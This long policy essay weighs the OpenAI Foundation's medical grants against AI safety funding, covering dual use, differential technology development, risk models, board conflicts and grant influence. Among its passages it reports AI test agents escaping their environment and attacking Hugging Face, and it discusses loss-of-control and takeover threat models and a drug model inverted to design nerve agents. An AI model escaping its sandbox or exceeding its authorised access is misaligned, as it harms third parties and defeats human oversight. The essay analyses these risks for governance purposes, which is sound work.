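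The fairness argument has some force here because the foundation exists to benefit all of humanity, and most people do not share its directors' beliefs about AI. If people could agree in advance on how to spend an AI company's charitable fortune, many would want some of it to go to medicine. Others would probably ask for food or cash, which the mission does not allow. The directors cannot consistently use this hypothetical agreement to justify funding Alzheimer's research while ignoring any support it gives to cash transfers.

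Some of Karnofsky's practical reasons also apply to the foundation more than others. The foundation is large enough to face diminishing returns, and it would benefit from having experienced staff in both fields if its views changed. It has less use for the ability to advise donors with different values, since its money comes from OpenAI shares. Anthropic's fund has no fixed charitable purpose, so it could adopt the full version of the rule.

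Diversification requires a funder to put significant resources behind every outlook it finds plausible, so the OpenAI Foundation could not use it to defend a large health programme while spending very little on safety.

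## Whether applied work makes advanced AI safer or more dangerous

Safety and health grants compete for a foundation's budget, but a grant for one can also help or harm the other. Cheaper DNA sequencing helps doctors diagnose patients and health officials detect engineered viruses. An AI model that designs useful proteins could also help someone design a toxin. Health grants that lower the risk from AI fit even the steering reading of the OpenAI Foundation's mission. If a health grant would raise that risk, the foundation has a reason to refuse it, even if patients would benefit.

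Applied work can affect both the risk that people lose control of a very capable AI system and the risk that someone uses AI to do deliberate harm, for example by designing a pathogen. A system that is nearly harmless in one of these respects can still be dangerous in the other.

### Dual use and the order in which technologies arrive

Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics led to modern computing and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. Michael Nielsen, whom Berger and Oehlsen quote, thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons.

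In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He called this differential technology development. He thought governments could rarely stop a technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would have to hold everywhere and, for some technologies, a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. In biology, this approach means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom considered research that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security, though it might still help against natural diseases.

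Most of the OpenAI Foundation's medical programme is neutral by this standard. A better blood test for Alzheimer's, for example, doesn't protect anyone from a rogue AI system or an engineered virus. The foundation's work on bio-resilience is much closer to the technologies on Bostrom's list.

Funders who accept the principle of differential development can still disagree about which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom himself wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help people deal with other threats and they would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Many people who now favour the principle want the most capable AI to arrive later.

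Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, revived the idea in an essay answering a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) further develops his version, which is to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, provided they do not concentrate power in a central authority. Bostrom was willing to rely on powerful states, and even on pre-emptive force in an extreme case, but Buterin worries that the authority may itself be the source of danger, since governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

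Buterin also argues that the tools people need to survive are closely related to the tools that help them thrive. For example, long Covid researchers are studying how viruses persist in the body, and there are signs that persistent viruses may contribute to Alzheimer's. If they do, some Alzheimer's research and some pandemic research would share the same science. The foundation's trial of an older shingles vaccine against Alzheimer's is its closest grant to this overlap. But the trial would improve pandemic defences only indirectly, because a shingles vaccine does not stop a new virus.

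The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody will have time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the dangerous technology. In response, he proposed legal liability for the users, sellers and developers of AI. If that proves too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Bostrom's original advice was to slow some technologies as well as speed up others, and protective grants only do the latter.

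In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann expected any separation of useful technologies from harmful ones to break down within a decade. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that even a few years of separation could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

### How safety and progress help each other

Berger and Oehlsen argue that a serious accident can set a useful technology back for decades. They cite nuclear power, one of the safest sources of energy. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did harden public opposition to it, but they overstate the effect when they write that the backlash kept new plants from coming online for 30 years. Plants already under construction continued to open until the 1990s, and orders for new ones had begun to fall before the accident. A pandemic caused by a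 pathogen designed with AI could similarly turn the public against medical AI, so a funder that cares only about medicine still has a reason to pay for some safety work.

Progress can also make new protections possible. SecureBio's staff can look for unknown pathogens in wastewater only because modern machines read billions of genetic fragments at low cost. Better AI models have let safety researchers run experiments on questions they could once only discuss in theory. Theorem, a start-up, uses AI to extend formal verification, a method of proving mathematically that software does what its designers intended.

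All these examples involve general tools. Sequencing became cheap because scientists and doctors wanted it for many purposes, and pandemic detection then benefited. A drug for one disease is unlikely to have such wide effects. The argument from mutual support is therefore stronger for funding instruments and measurement methods than for funding particular cures.

Berger and Oehlsen admit that safety and progress can also conflict. Ethics boards, which the US government began to require after serious abuses of research subjects, now often delay low-risk studies by months. In an example of too little caution, the United States lifted a funding ban in 2017 on research that could make pathogens more dangerous and did not restore it until May 2025. They think the most fundamental conflict is that nobody can know the full risks of a discovery before making it.

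### Clancy's estimate

Clancy, an economist at Coefficient Giving, tried to measure this conflict. He asked whether faster science is still worthwhile if it also brings forward the date when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He calls the period after that date the "time of perils".

In the simplest version of his model, a parent can delay the time of perils by a year, at the cost of a year of science. The year of science would expose the parent's child to one more dangerous year. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born, so two lives are at stake. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild gains from them. The parent should be indifferent when:

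d* = (x + y) / 2

Here d* is the extra yearly risk of death at which costs and benefits are equal, x is the proportion by which a year of science improves a lifetime through higher income, and y is the improvement from longer life. Clancy estimates x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, so d* is about 0.2%.

His full model adds up the welfare of everyone alive now or in the future, with and without a one-year pause in science, and gives a break-even risk of 0.13–0.15% a year. For the actual risk, he used forecasts from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The rest were subject experts, including 14 in biosecurity. The two groups still disagreed widely after debating each other.

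| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Equivalent in extra pandemics like Covid-19 in 2021 | One every 48 years | One every 2.5 years |
| Good done by a dollar of science, compared with giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year | 68 times as much | 48 times as much |
| Extra yearly risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
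| Value of the long-run future above which faster science is a bad bet, in years of present world welfare | About 19,000 to 91,000 | About 95 to 470 |

If extra deaths are the only harm counted, the benefits of science far outweigh it. Even the experts' estimate of the risk is less than a third of the level at which the harm would equal the benefits. The possibility of extinction makes the result much less certain. Someone who expects humanity to enjoy the equivalent of another 1,000 years at today's level should want slower science if the experts are right and faster science if the superforecasters are right.

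Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests they are generally pessimistic. In an earlier study, experts' forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022 added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, but apparently only one occurred. None of this is strong evidence about engineered pandemics, which have no track record. Berger and Oehlsen report that Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts badly underestimate the danger. They call that view unusually plausible, partly because of new evidence since the tournament.

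Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case slowing science would not help. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner. Multiplying 25% by both 50% chances gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance that the experts' extinction risk applies could still outweigh the benefits of faster science. The average risk would then be about 0.0014% a year, nine times the superforecasters' figure. At that level, faster science would do more expected harm than good for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. This calculation omits the cases in which faster science brings safety sooner, which might cancel much of the harm. Clancy declines to base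 a decision on such calculations and recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

Clancy's result also depends on the world changing slowly. He assumes that science takes 74 years to benefit the average person, about 20 for discoveries to become technology and another 54 for the technology to spread around the world. The time of perils begins after 15 years. He allows a 2% chance each year that something like transformative AI makes past trends useless as a guide, which leaves a 22% chance that they still hold after 74 years. If the yearly chance were 10%, the chance of their still holding would be 0.04%, and nearly all the benefits in the model would disappear. People who expect powerful AI within a few years therefore cannot use his estimate to show that ordinary science is worth its risks.

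The estimate also can't show whether a particular medical grant is dangerous. Clancy studied science on average and counted only biological threats. He left out the risk from AI because AI companies drive progress in AI and work largely outside academic science. A trial of lithium orotate gives nobody new skill in engineering viruses, so the dangers he counted hardly apply to it. They apply much more to tools that speed up all of biology.

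### The 20% rule

Coefficient Giving faces this problem in its grants for metascience, the study of how institutions can better fund and conduct research. Clancy leads the fund that makes these grants. Better research institutions could produce more medicines, but they could also help people create new biological dangers. Coefficient Giving therefore decided to devote about 20% of its metascience portfolio to work that helps biosecurity. Berger and Oehlsen believe this is enough for the whole portfolio to reduce biological risk.

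Berger and Oehlsen give no calculation to support the rule. For it to work, each dollar of the 20% must reduce risk more than four times as much as each dollar of the other 80% raises it. That is plausible if most metascience grants raise the risk only slightly, but they also say that the protective work is not optimised for biosecurity. The 20% also offsets the risk only if Coefficient Giving's separate biosecurity team would not have spent the same money on biosecurity anyway.

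The rule would require the OpenAI Foundation to fund about $56 million of protective work alongside its $225 million or more in science grants. SecureBio's $17.2 million would not be enough, but the whole resilience programme might be. The foundation probably needs a smaller offset, since most of its medical grants have little to do with pathogens. A funder using such a rule also still has to check each grant, because the average risk can be low even when one project is very dangerous.

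### Narrow medical AI

Some people hope that AI trained only on medicine can cure diseases without becoming dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, examined this hope in its September 2025 paper *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*. The paper's scenario is a single international project with a mandate to stop at the first warning sign.

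The project would start with a weak AI that reads medical papers and extracts only the medical facts, writing them in a special-purpose language. Researchers would then train a second AI on those facts alone, because the papers themselves contain many clues about their human authors and the wider world. The second AI would learn nothing about human psychology, computer programming or how to build AI. MIRI thinks these subjects make a system dangerous sooner than medicine does, because they help it manipulate people, improve itself or reason about those who might switch it off. A medical system might therefore produce cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before it showed any warning sign.

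MIRI expects a medical AI to stop being narrow if it becomes capable enough, because some medical problems require general intelligence. A developer who keeps making the AI better at medicine will eventually make it better at reasoning in general. Medical facts also reflect the world that produced them, so a capable enough system could infer that this world exists and then work out programming for itself, as humans once did.

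MIRI opposes the project even with these precautions. It believes AI developers typically respond to a warning sign by trying fixes until the sign disappears, which may hide the problem instead of solving it. MIRI's staff say they would trust at most about ten people to run such a project, and that governments should not simply take their word for who those people are.

This argument concerns systems at or above human level. A small model that predicts whether a molecule will block the hERG channel is too weak to be dangerous by itself. But the argument does count against the idea that a powerful AI scientist would be safe because its work is medical.

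Narrow training also does not prevent misuse. A medical AI trained only on biology may raise little concern about control, since it may never have learned that people could switch it off. It could still be one of the most dangerous systems if misused, because it could be very good at designing a pathogen for someone who asks.

### Healthcare as protection for humanity

Andrew Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, reaches a very different conclusion. Critch is an AI researcher who works for UC Berkeley and co-founded a healthcare company with Jaan Tallinn, so he has a financial interest in the subject. He estimates a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result. He sees a further 50% chance of extinction by a slower route, which he calls industrial dehumanization. His case for healthcare rests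 on that slower route:

1. AI systems will become able to do all human work, and to do it obediently.
2. Industries that build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction and freight, could then grow without needing people as workers or customers.
3. Some people will knowingly let this happen, out of greed or short-sightedness, or because they think AI should replace humanity.
4. Industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well.
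5. If those industries gain enough from AI in the next few years, they can help keep the economy serving people.
6. Building AI businesses in healthcare therefore reduces the risk of extinction.

Obedient AI would not prevent human extinction if the people it obeyed did not care whether humanity survived. Critch guesses, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that between 1% and 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. If he is right, alignment research alone would not address a large risk.

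The weakest premise is that healthcare companies could protect people once machines can do everything. Americans already spend about $5 trillion a year on healthcare, close to a fifth of their economy. If the industry's size and lobbying power can protect humanity, most of that protection already exists, and a $100 million grant would add almost nothing. Healthcare companies also need patients who can pay, directly or through insurance and taxes. If people lose their incomes to machines, the industry will weaken just when they need its help, while the machine industries grow richer and more influential. Critch also calls for government rules that keep people involved in industry, and those rules seem likely to protect people more than the businesses would.

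Even if Critch's argument succeeds, it would favour investing in medical start-ups over most of what the OpenAI Foundation has funded. He wants businesses that grow by helping people, because their owners will defend human interests to keep their profits. Research grants for an open dataset or a trial of an off-patent drug do not create such owners.

Some of Critch's other reasons are easier to accept. Building AI for healthcare makes developers work out how an AI should care for people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent, which is a practical form of alignment. Americans and Chinese people would also be less alarmed by better hospitals in the other country than by better weapons there. Critch adds that people who do more good with current AI will feel less need to gamble on superintelligence. The effect could also be the opposite, since a patient helped by today's AI may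 want a more powerful version as soon as possible.

Critch still spends a day or a day and a half each week on the nearer danger, loss of control of AI. He says he chose healthcare partly because loss of control now gets more attention than it did when he started.

### Four grants compared

The effect of applied work on risk depends on what a grant pays for. The table compares four possible grants of similar size. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects.

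| Grant | Effect on loss of control | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Open toxicity dataset | Almost none | Slightly higher risk |
| General biological design model | Small | Possibly much higher risk |
| Pathogen detection | Almost none | Lower risk |
| Subsidised use of a frontier chatbot in clinics | Slightly higher risk | Almost none |

A toxicity dataset such as OpenADMET's helps chemists avoid harmful molecules, but the same information could help someone look for them. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, reversed a model that normally penalised toxicity so that it favoured toxic molecules. In six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. An attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the poison, and data on drug side effects would help with neither. A chemical weapon also cannot spread from person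 to person. The added risk is therefore small, and the foundation could reduce it further by withholding results on the most poisonous compounds.

A general biological design model is the most worrying of the four. Scientists could use it to design vaccines and enzymes, but the more general it is, the harder it is to limit what others design with it. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its model of DNA. This is a sensible precaution, but anyone can download the model and train it further on the missing sequences. A funder could pay for independent testing before release and make the grant conditional on restricted access if the results are bad. The harms Clancy describes apply most directly to this kind of grant, so it most needs to be offset by protective work.

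Pathogen detection is the clearest case of differential technology development. Early warning gives officials time to isolate patients and start work on a vaccine, which makes an attack less destructive and perhaps less tempting. An attacker might learn from published results how to avoid detection, but sequencing everything in a sample makes evasion difficult. Detection would reduce the harm from a rogue AI only if the AI used a pathogen.

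Subsidising a frontier chatbot in clinics could help patients more quickly than any of the other grants, but it would also send revenue to a company that is building more powerful general systems. A grant of $50 million would increase risk only a tiny amount, because these companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year. A company also has good commercial reasons to offer clinics a discount itself. If the clinics chose ChatGPT, the OpenAI Foundation would be buying products from a company in which it owns about 26%. A grant to study how well chatbots from several companies respect patients' wishes would keep the benefit Critch hopes for without adding much to demand.

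Some health grants reduce the risk from AI, but the foundation already classes most of these as resilience. The Alzheimer's and cancer programmes probably have little effect on that risk either way. Mowshowitz is therefore right that most medical grants do little to make AGI safe, but the fear that they speed up dangerous AI applies to only a few.

### What delay costs

Supporters of faster AI often argue that delay causes deaths. About 150,000 people die every day, many from diseases that better medicine could prevent. If powerful AI will produce that medicine, each year of delay means millions of avoidable deaths. Buterin, who takes AI risk seriously, also says the harm from delaying technology is hard to overstate. He adds that an agreement to slow down is unstable, because whoever secretly breaks it gets ahead.

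This is a serious argument against a pause in AI development, but it does not settle the question. About 150,000 people die each day, or about 55 million a year. Suppose that powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths and that a pause would delay it by one year. The pause would then result in about 27 million deaths, compared with more than 8 billion in a catastrophe that killed everyone. Counting only people alive today, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about a third of a percentage point. The threshold is lower if we count years of life instead of lives, because most people who die of disease are old. But a pause that only let less careful developers catch up would result in those deaths without making a catastrophe less likely.

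The argument applies much less to how a foundation divides its grants. Paying for alignment research instead of an Alzheimer's trial delays the trial, not AI, and only until another funder pays for it. The deaths during that delay are a real reason not to choose safety, but their number depends on one treatment and who else might fund it. Citing all the deaths that AI might one day prevent greatly exaggerates what the health grant would achieve.

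Some safety grants affect the pace of AI development. Campaigns for a pause and research into how governments could enforce one are meant to slow it. Funders of this work should count delayed medical advances among its harms. The delay would be smaller if the rules covered only the most capable general models and exempted specialised medical tools, but some medical research would still slow down because scientists increasingly use general models. Other safety grants could speed AI up. If researchers find a reliable way to make AI systems follow instructions, companies will have better products to sell and fewer reasons to delay releasing them.

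## What health grants do to a funder's credibility

Health grants can change how people see a funder, but arguments about the OpenAI Foundation's reputation often confuse trust, trustworthiness and influence. People trust a foundation when they believe it will do what it promises. Its trustworthiness depends on who runs it, what those people stand to gain and who checks their decisions. It has influence over its grantees if its money makes them quieter or friendlier. A grant for Alzheimer's research might greatly increase trust in the foundation without making it more trustworthy. The grant might also not suppress any criticism, since few Alzheimer's researchers were planning to criticise OpenAI.

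Giving can increase trust. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012), in *Charity as a Substitute for Reputation*, studied eBay sellers who listed matching products with and without a promised donation. Buyers preferred the charity listings, especially from new sellers with little record to judge. Sellers who gave a lot also drew fewer complaints, so buyers in that market were right to see giving as a good sign. Public trust in OpenAI could be badly misplaced for a long time, because the public can't check an AI company's safety work the way an eBay buyer can check whether a parcel is as described.

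### Two boards with nearly the same members

Critics distrust the foundation mainly because most of its directors are also directors of OpenAI, the company it is supposed to supervise. Benson Varghese, a Texas lawyer, told Nonprofit Quarterly that when boards overlap too much, it becomes hard to tell whose interests a board is serving.

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, seven of the foundation's eight directors also voted on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promised in *Our structure* that within a year a second director would serve on the foundation's board alone. But the first new directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, vote on both boards. They joined in July 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026).

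On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. OpenAI therefore met the deadline about seven weeks early. But because it added a newcomer instead of moving an existing director, the number of people voting on both boards has risen from seven of eight to nine of eleven. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

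OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance. This reason has some merit, because directors who know the company's plans can question its managers better than outsiders can. But Kolter and Christiano can learn those plans as observers, without owing any duty to the company's investors.

Some directors also have business interests connected to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) adds that Vélez's and Vince's companies are customers large enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. These ties don't prove that any director has put private interests first, and they are unrelated to medicine.

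The medical programme adds one conflict of interest. If the foundation's safety committee held back a model and the share price fell by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, more than the minimum it has pledged to give in a year. The company's directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, but Taylor counts medical breakthroughs as part of the mission. A director could therefore argue that a high share price serves the mission because it pays for cures. The same shares fund safety grants, but releasing a risky model to fund safety research would be strange.

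The foundation could weaken this conflict by selling shares and still keep its power over the company's board, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) also point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, unions and philanthropies that wants the foundation to diversify its assets in case AI companies lose value. Diversifying would also leave the directors with less money at stake when they decide whether to stop a model.

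Critics often contrast OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and spends heavily on health research. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company in November 2025, so the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) is too generous in describing the foundation's board as fully independent. The two boards still overlap far less than OpenAI's do. The Danish case suggests that a foundation can control a company and fund medicine on a large scale without sharing nearly all its directors with it.

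### The charge that popular grants distract from oversight

Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told the Chronicle that the foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spent. Orson Aguilar, who runs LatinoProsperity, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Their remarks point towards a broader argument about distraction, which would run like this:

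1. The foundation can do most to prevent harm through its power over OpenAI.
2. Outsiders can rarely see how well it uses that power.
3. They can easily see a grant for Alzheimer's research, and they like it.
4. They therefore judge the foundation by its grants and ask fewer questions about its oversight.
5. Directors who face fewer questions supervise the company less carefully.

Recent events support the first two steps. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part in the attack. On 27 June staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The public does not know whether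 anyone told the foundation's safety committee about the earlier escapes.

Some evidence also suggests that the foundation has put grantmaking ahead of oversight. Not For Private Gain found no sign that it employed anyone to help the safety committee, whose members are all part-time directors, although it had hired several people to make grants. In February 2026, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied. The safety committee is responsible for examining such complaints, and a large staff of medical grantmakers would not help it do that.

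Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. But he gave few details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays addressed serious dangers.

The fourth step in the argument looks doubtful. A year of popular grants has not prevented scrutiny. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. There might have been more scrutiny without the grants, but nobody can measure that.

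Cancelling the Alzheimer's programme would not by itself improve oversight. OpenAI has to supply the staff and access that the foundation reasonably needs for oversight, so oversight and grantmaking do not draw on the same budget. They do share the directors' time and the effort of recruiting, which may matter more while the foundation is so short of people. Bracy and Aguilar have good grounds to complain about weak oversight, but their complaint would be just as strong if every grant went to alignment research. Alignment grants might even distract from the problem more than a shingles vaccine trial would, because people could more easily mistake them for evidence that OpenAI's own models are safe.

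When he joined the OpenAI foundation's board, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while stressing that the numbers did not come from a precise model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make that risk acceptable. He also said that his appointment was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders can learn very little from medical grants, and would learn much more from a list of the times the safety committee had delayed a model, with its reasons. Not For Private Gain have asked OpenAI to publish such a list, along with figures for the committee's staff and funding, in the annual report on its mission that the attorneys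 general require.

### Whether doing good leads people to behave worse

Directors could also become careless because the grants make them feel they have already done their part, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested this by setting up a firm and hiring more than 3,000 people for a short job. They told some of the workers about the firm's charitable giving, then measured how many shirked the work they had been paid to do. The charity message increased the number who shirked by 24%, and further versions of the experiment suggested that moral licensing was the cause.

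This experiment is well designed, because the workers were randomly assigned a message and did not know they were being studied. But it is only weak evidence about the OpenAI Foundation. The workers did a brief job for a stranger and could cheat in private, whereas the foundation's directors have legal duties, long-standing reputations and two attorneys general watching them. The wider research on moral licensing is also shaky. Kuper and Bott (2019) re-examined it and found that the average effect shrank, perhaps to almost nothing, once they adjusted for journals' preference for positive results.

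The experiment may apply better to OpenAI's employees. An engineer who believes the company's success will pay for an Alzheimer's cure might find it easier to skip a tedious safety check. Nobody has tested this. If the effect exists, any grant that employees are proud of would produce it, including a safety grant.

### Money that returns to OpenAI

A charity's grants can also bring in customers for a company. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) calculates that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over several years, counting the People-First AI Fund and money passed through intermediaries. Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, thinks people at the company almost certainly see the grants as marketing that encourages newsrooms to adopt its products and may soften demands for regulation or taxes. He still would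 not refuse the money, because newsrooms need it and should be experimenting with AI.

The foundation replies that its community grants are unrestricted and that recipients can choose any company's AI products or none, which answers the charge that it requires purchases. Grantees could still choose ChatGPT because they know its name and feel grateful, but OpenAI would earn little from this. If each of the 163 organisations in the second People-First fund bought 50 subscriptions at $300 a year, OpenAI would receive about $2.4 million a year, which is 5% of the $50 million that the foundation gave them and too little to be the motive for the grants.

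Tofel's point about regulation matters more, because a single favourable law could be worth billions of dollars to OpenAI. Both versions of the charge are weak when applied to medical research. The Arc Institute trains its own models on its own laboratory data, and OpenAI earns nothing from sales of an off-patent drug. The foundation could remove most of the remaining doubt by publishing how much its grantees spend on OpenAI's products.

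### Grants to the foundation's critics

One of the foundation's first grants went to people who attack it, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted to buy silence. The grant gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of religious and community groups that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. Joseph Tomás McKellar, PICO's executive director, told the Chronicle that the money came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. He said PICO would stay in the coalition.

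The grant is good evidence that the foundation does not exclude its critics, but it can also be read as an attempt to win them over. McKellar said PICO would keep urging the foundation to expand its grantmaking. That is a friendlier demand than the coalition's earlier one, which was that OpenAI's charitable assets go to an entirely independent nonprofit. PICO may have wanted more grants all along. One organisation's behaviour after one grant doesn't show whether the money softened its demands, because nobody knows what PICO would have said without it.

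The coalition as a whole is still speaking out. In July 2026, seven months after the first grants, Aguilar and Bracy publicly asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to delay OpenAI's share sale, or attach conditions to it, until the company disclosed its governance risks. The OpenAI Foundation also has less influence over its recipients than many funders do, because it gave most of its second round of grants to new partners. A group that holds back criticism in the hope of another grant usually won't get one, though it may not know that.

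OpenAI has treated some critics far less generously. During the lawsuit with Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, for internal messages about their organising and funding, to find out whether Musk was behind them. A company facing a claim of more than $100 billion could reasonably look into that, but the nonprofits saw the subpoenas as intimidation. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, and Johnston said insurers then refused to cover his group because of the dispute. A nonprofit deciding whether to criticise OpenAI would remember both the grant to PICO and the subpoenas.

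Researchers could test whether the grants discourage criticism of OpenAI by comparing coalition members that received money with similar members that were turned down. They would count how often each group criticised OpenAI in public before and after the decision. If the funded members criticised OpenAI less afterwards and the others did not, the grants would be the likely reason.

Companies have sometimes asked for such favours openly. In 1994 Philip Morris, the cigarette maker, was fighting a proposed smoking ban in New York and threatening to leave the city. It asked arts organisations it had supported to tell the city council what its departure would cost them. There is no evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has done anything similar. Tofel worries that donors don't need to ask, because the temptation to go easy on them grows with the size of their gifts.

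### Studies of what corporate giving buys

Economists have found signs of influence without open requests. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, examined the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to American federal regulators on proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. They matched the comments with records of grants from companies' charitable foundations and found three patterns:

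- Shortly after receiving a company's grant, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- The text of its comments was closer to the company's than that of comments from nonprofits without a recent grant.
- When recent grantees had commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was also closer to what the company had written.

The timing makes it hard to explain these patterns by long-standing agreement between donors and grantees alone. But companies might give to a nonprofit that already agrees with them because they know a rule is coming, and the money would then help it speak without changing its views. Either way, regulators would be misled if they thought the nonprofit was independent.

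*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), an earlier study by several of the same economists, showed that a company's foundation gave more to charities in a congressional district when the district's representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. The giving fell when the representative left Congress. The study estimated that 6.3% of American corporate giving may be politically motivated, an amount 2.5 times what companies' political action committees give to candidates.

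Both studies concern foundations that companies control, while the OpenAI Foundation legally controls its company. Because the two share nine directors, the difference may be smaller in practice than in law. The findings therefore apply fairly well to the foundation's community grants, since legal aid groups, newsrooms and local charities often speak about regulation. They apply less well to its Alzheimer's programme, because neuroscientists seldom comment on rules for AI models, though their universities sometimes do. The foundation also publishes the names of its community grantees, so regulators can find the connection, whereas Bertrand and her colleagues studied grants that are hard to trace. The 6.3% is an average across many companies and cannot show what motivates any one of them.

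The best evidence on whether funders influence research results comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed comparisons between manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices and studies with other funding. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. The reviewers could not explain the gap by the usual measures of study quality, though manufacturers may sponsor more promising products.

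In those studies the sponsor had a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI has no product whose sales depend on whether lithium orotate slows Alzheimer's disease, but it has a large interest in whether chatbots harm children and whether its models pass safety tests. The foundation's resilience programme is meant to fund research on both. In late 2025 OpenAI also started a $2 million research programme on the harms of AI, which some critics called "grantwashing" because it could entangle researchers with the company they were studying. If funding biases research on AI as it appears to bias research on drugs, the foundation's safety grants are more exposed to this bias than its health grants.

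The foundation could reduce the bias by funding model testing through an independent body, such as a university consortium or public agency, and letting it choose the researchers. The foundation could also require grantees to register their methods in advance and publish whatever they find. These protections matter less for medical grants, unless the research evaluates OpenAI's own models in hospitals.

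### Whether visible benefits win public support

Health grants may also add to a funder's credibility by making people more willing to listen when it warns about AI's dangers. Many people see AI as a threat to their jobs or their children, and a treatment it helped discover would show them a benefit. A funder that spoke only of catastrophe might seem to dislike the technology altogether.

Surveys support part of this. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults which tasks AI should play a role in, and developing new medicines was among the more popular. Two earlier Pew surveys asked about medical care, and Gallup asked about safety rules in spring 2025.

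| Survey of American adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Should AI play at least a small role in developing new medicines? | 66% yes |
| Pew, August 2024 | How will AI affect medical care over 20 years? | 44% expect a positive effect |
| Pew, December 2022 | How would you feel if your own doctor relied on AI? | 60% uncomfortable, 39% comfortable |
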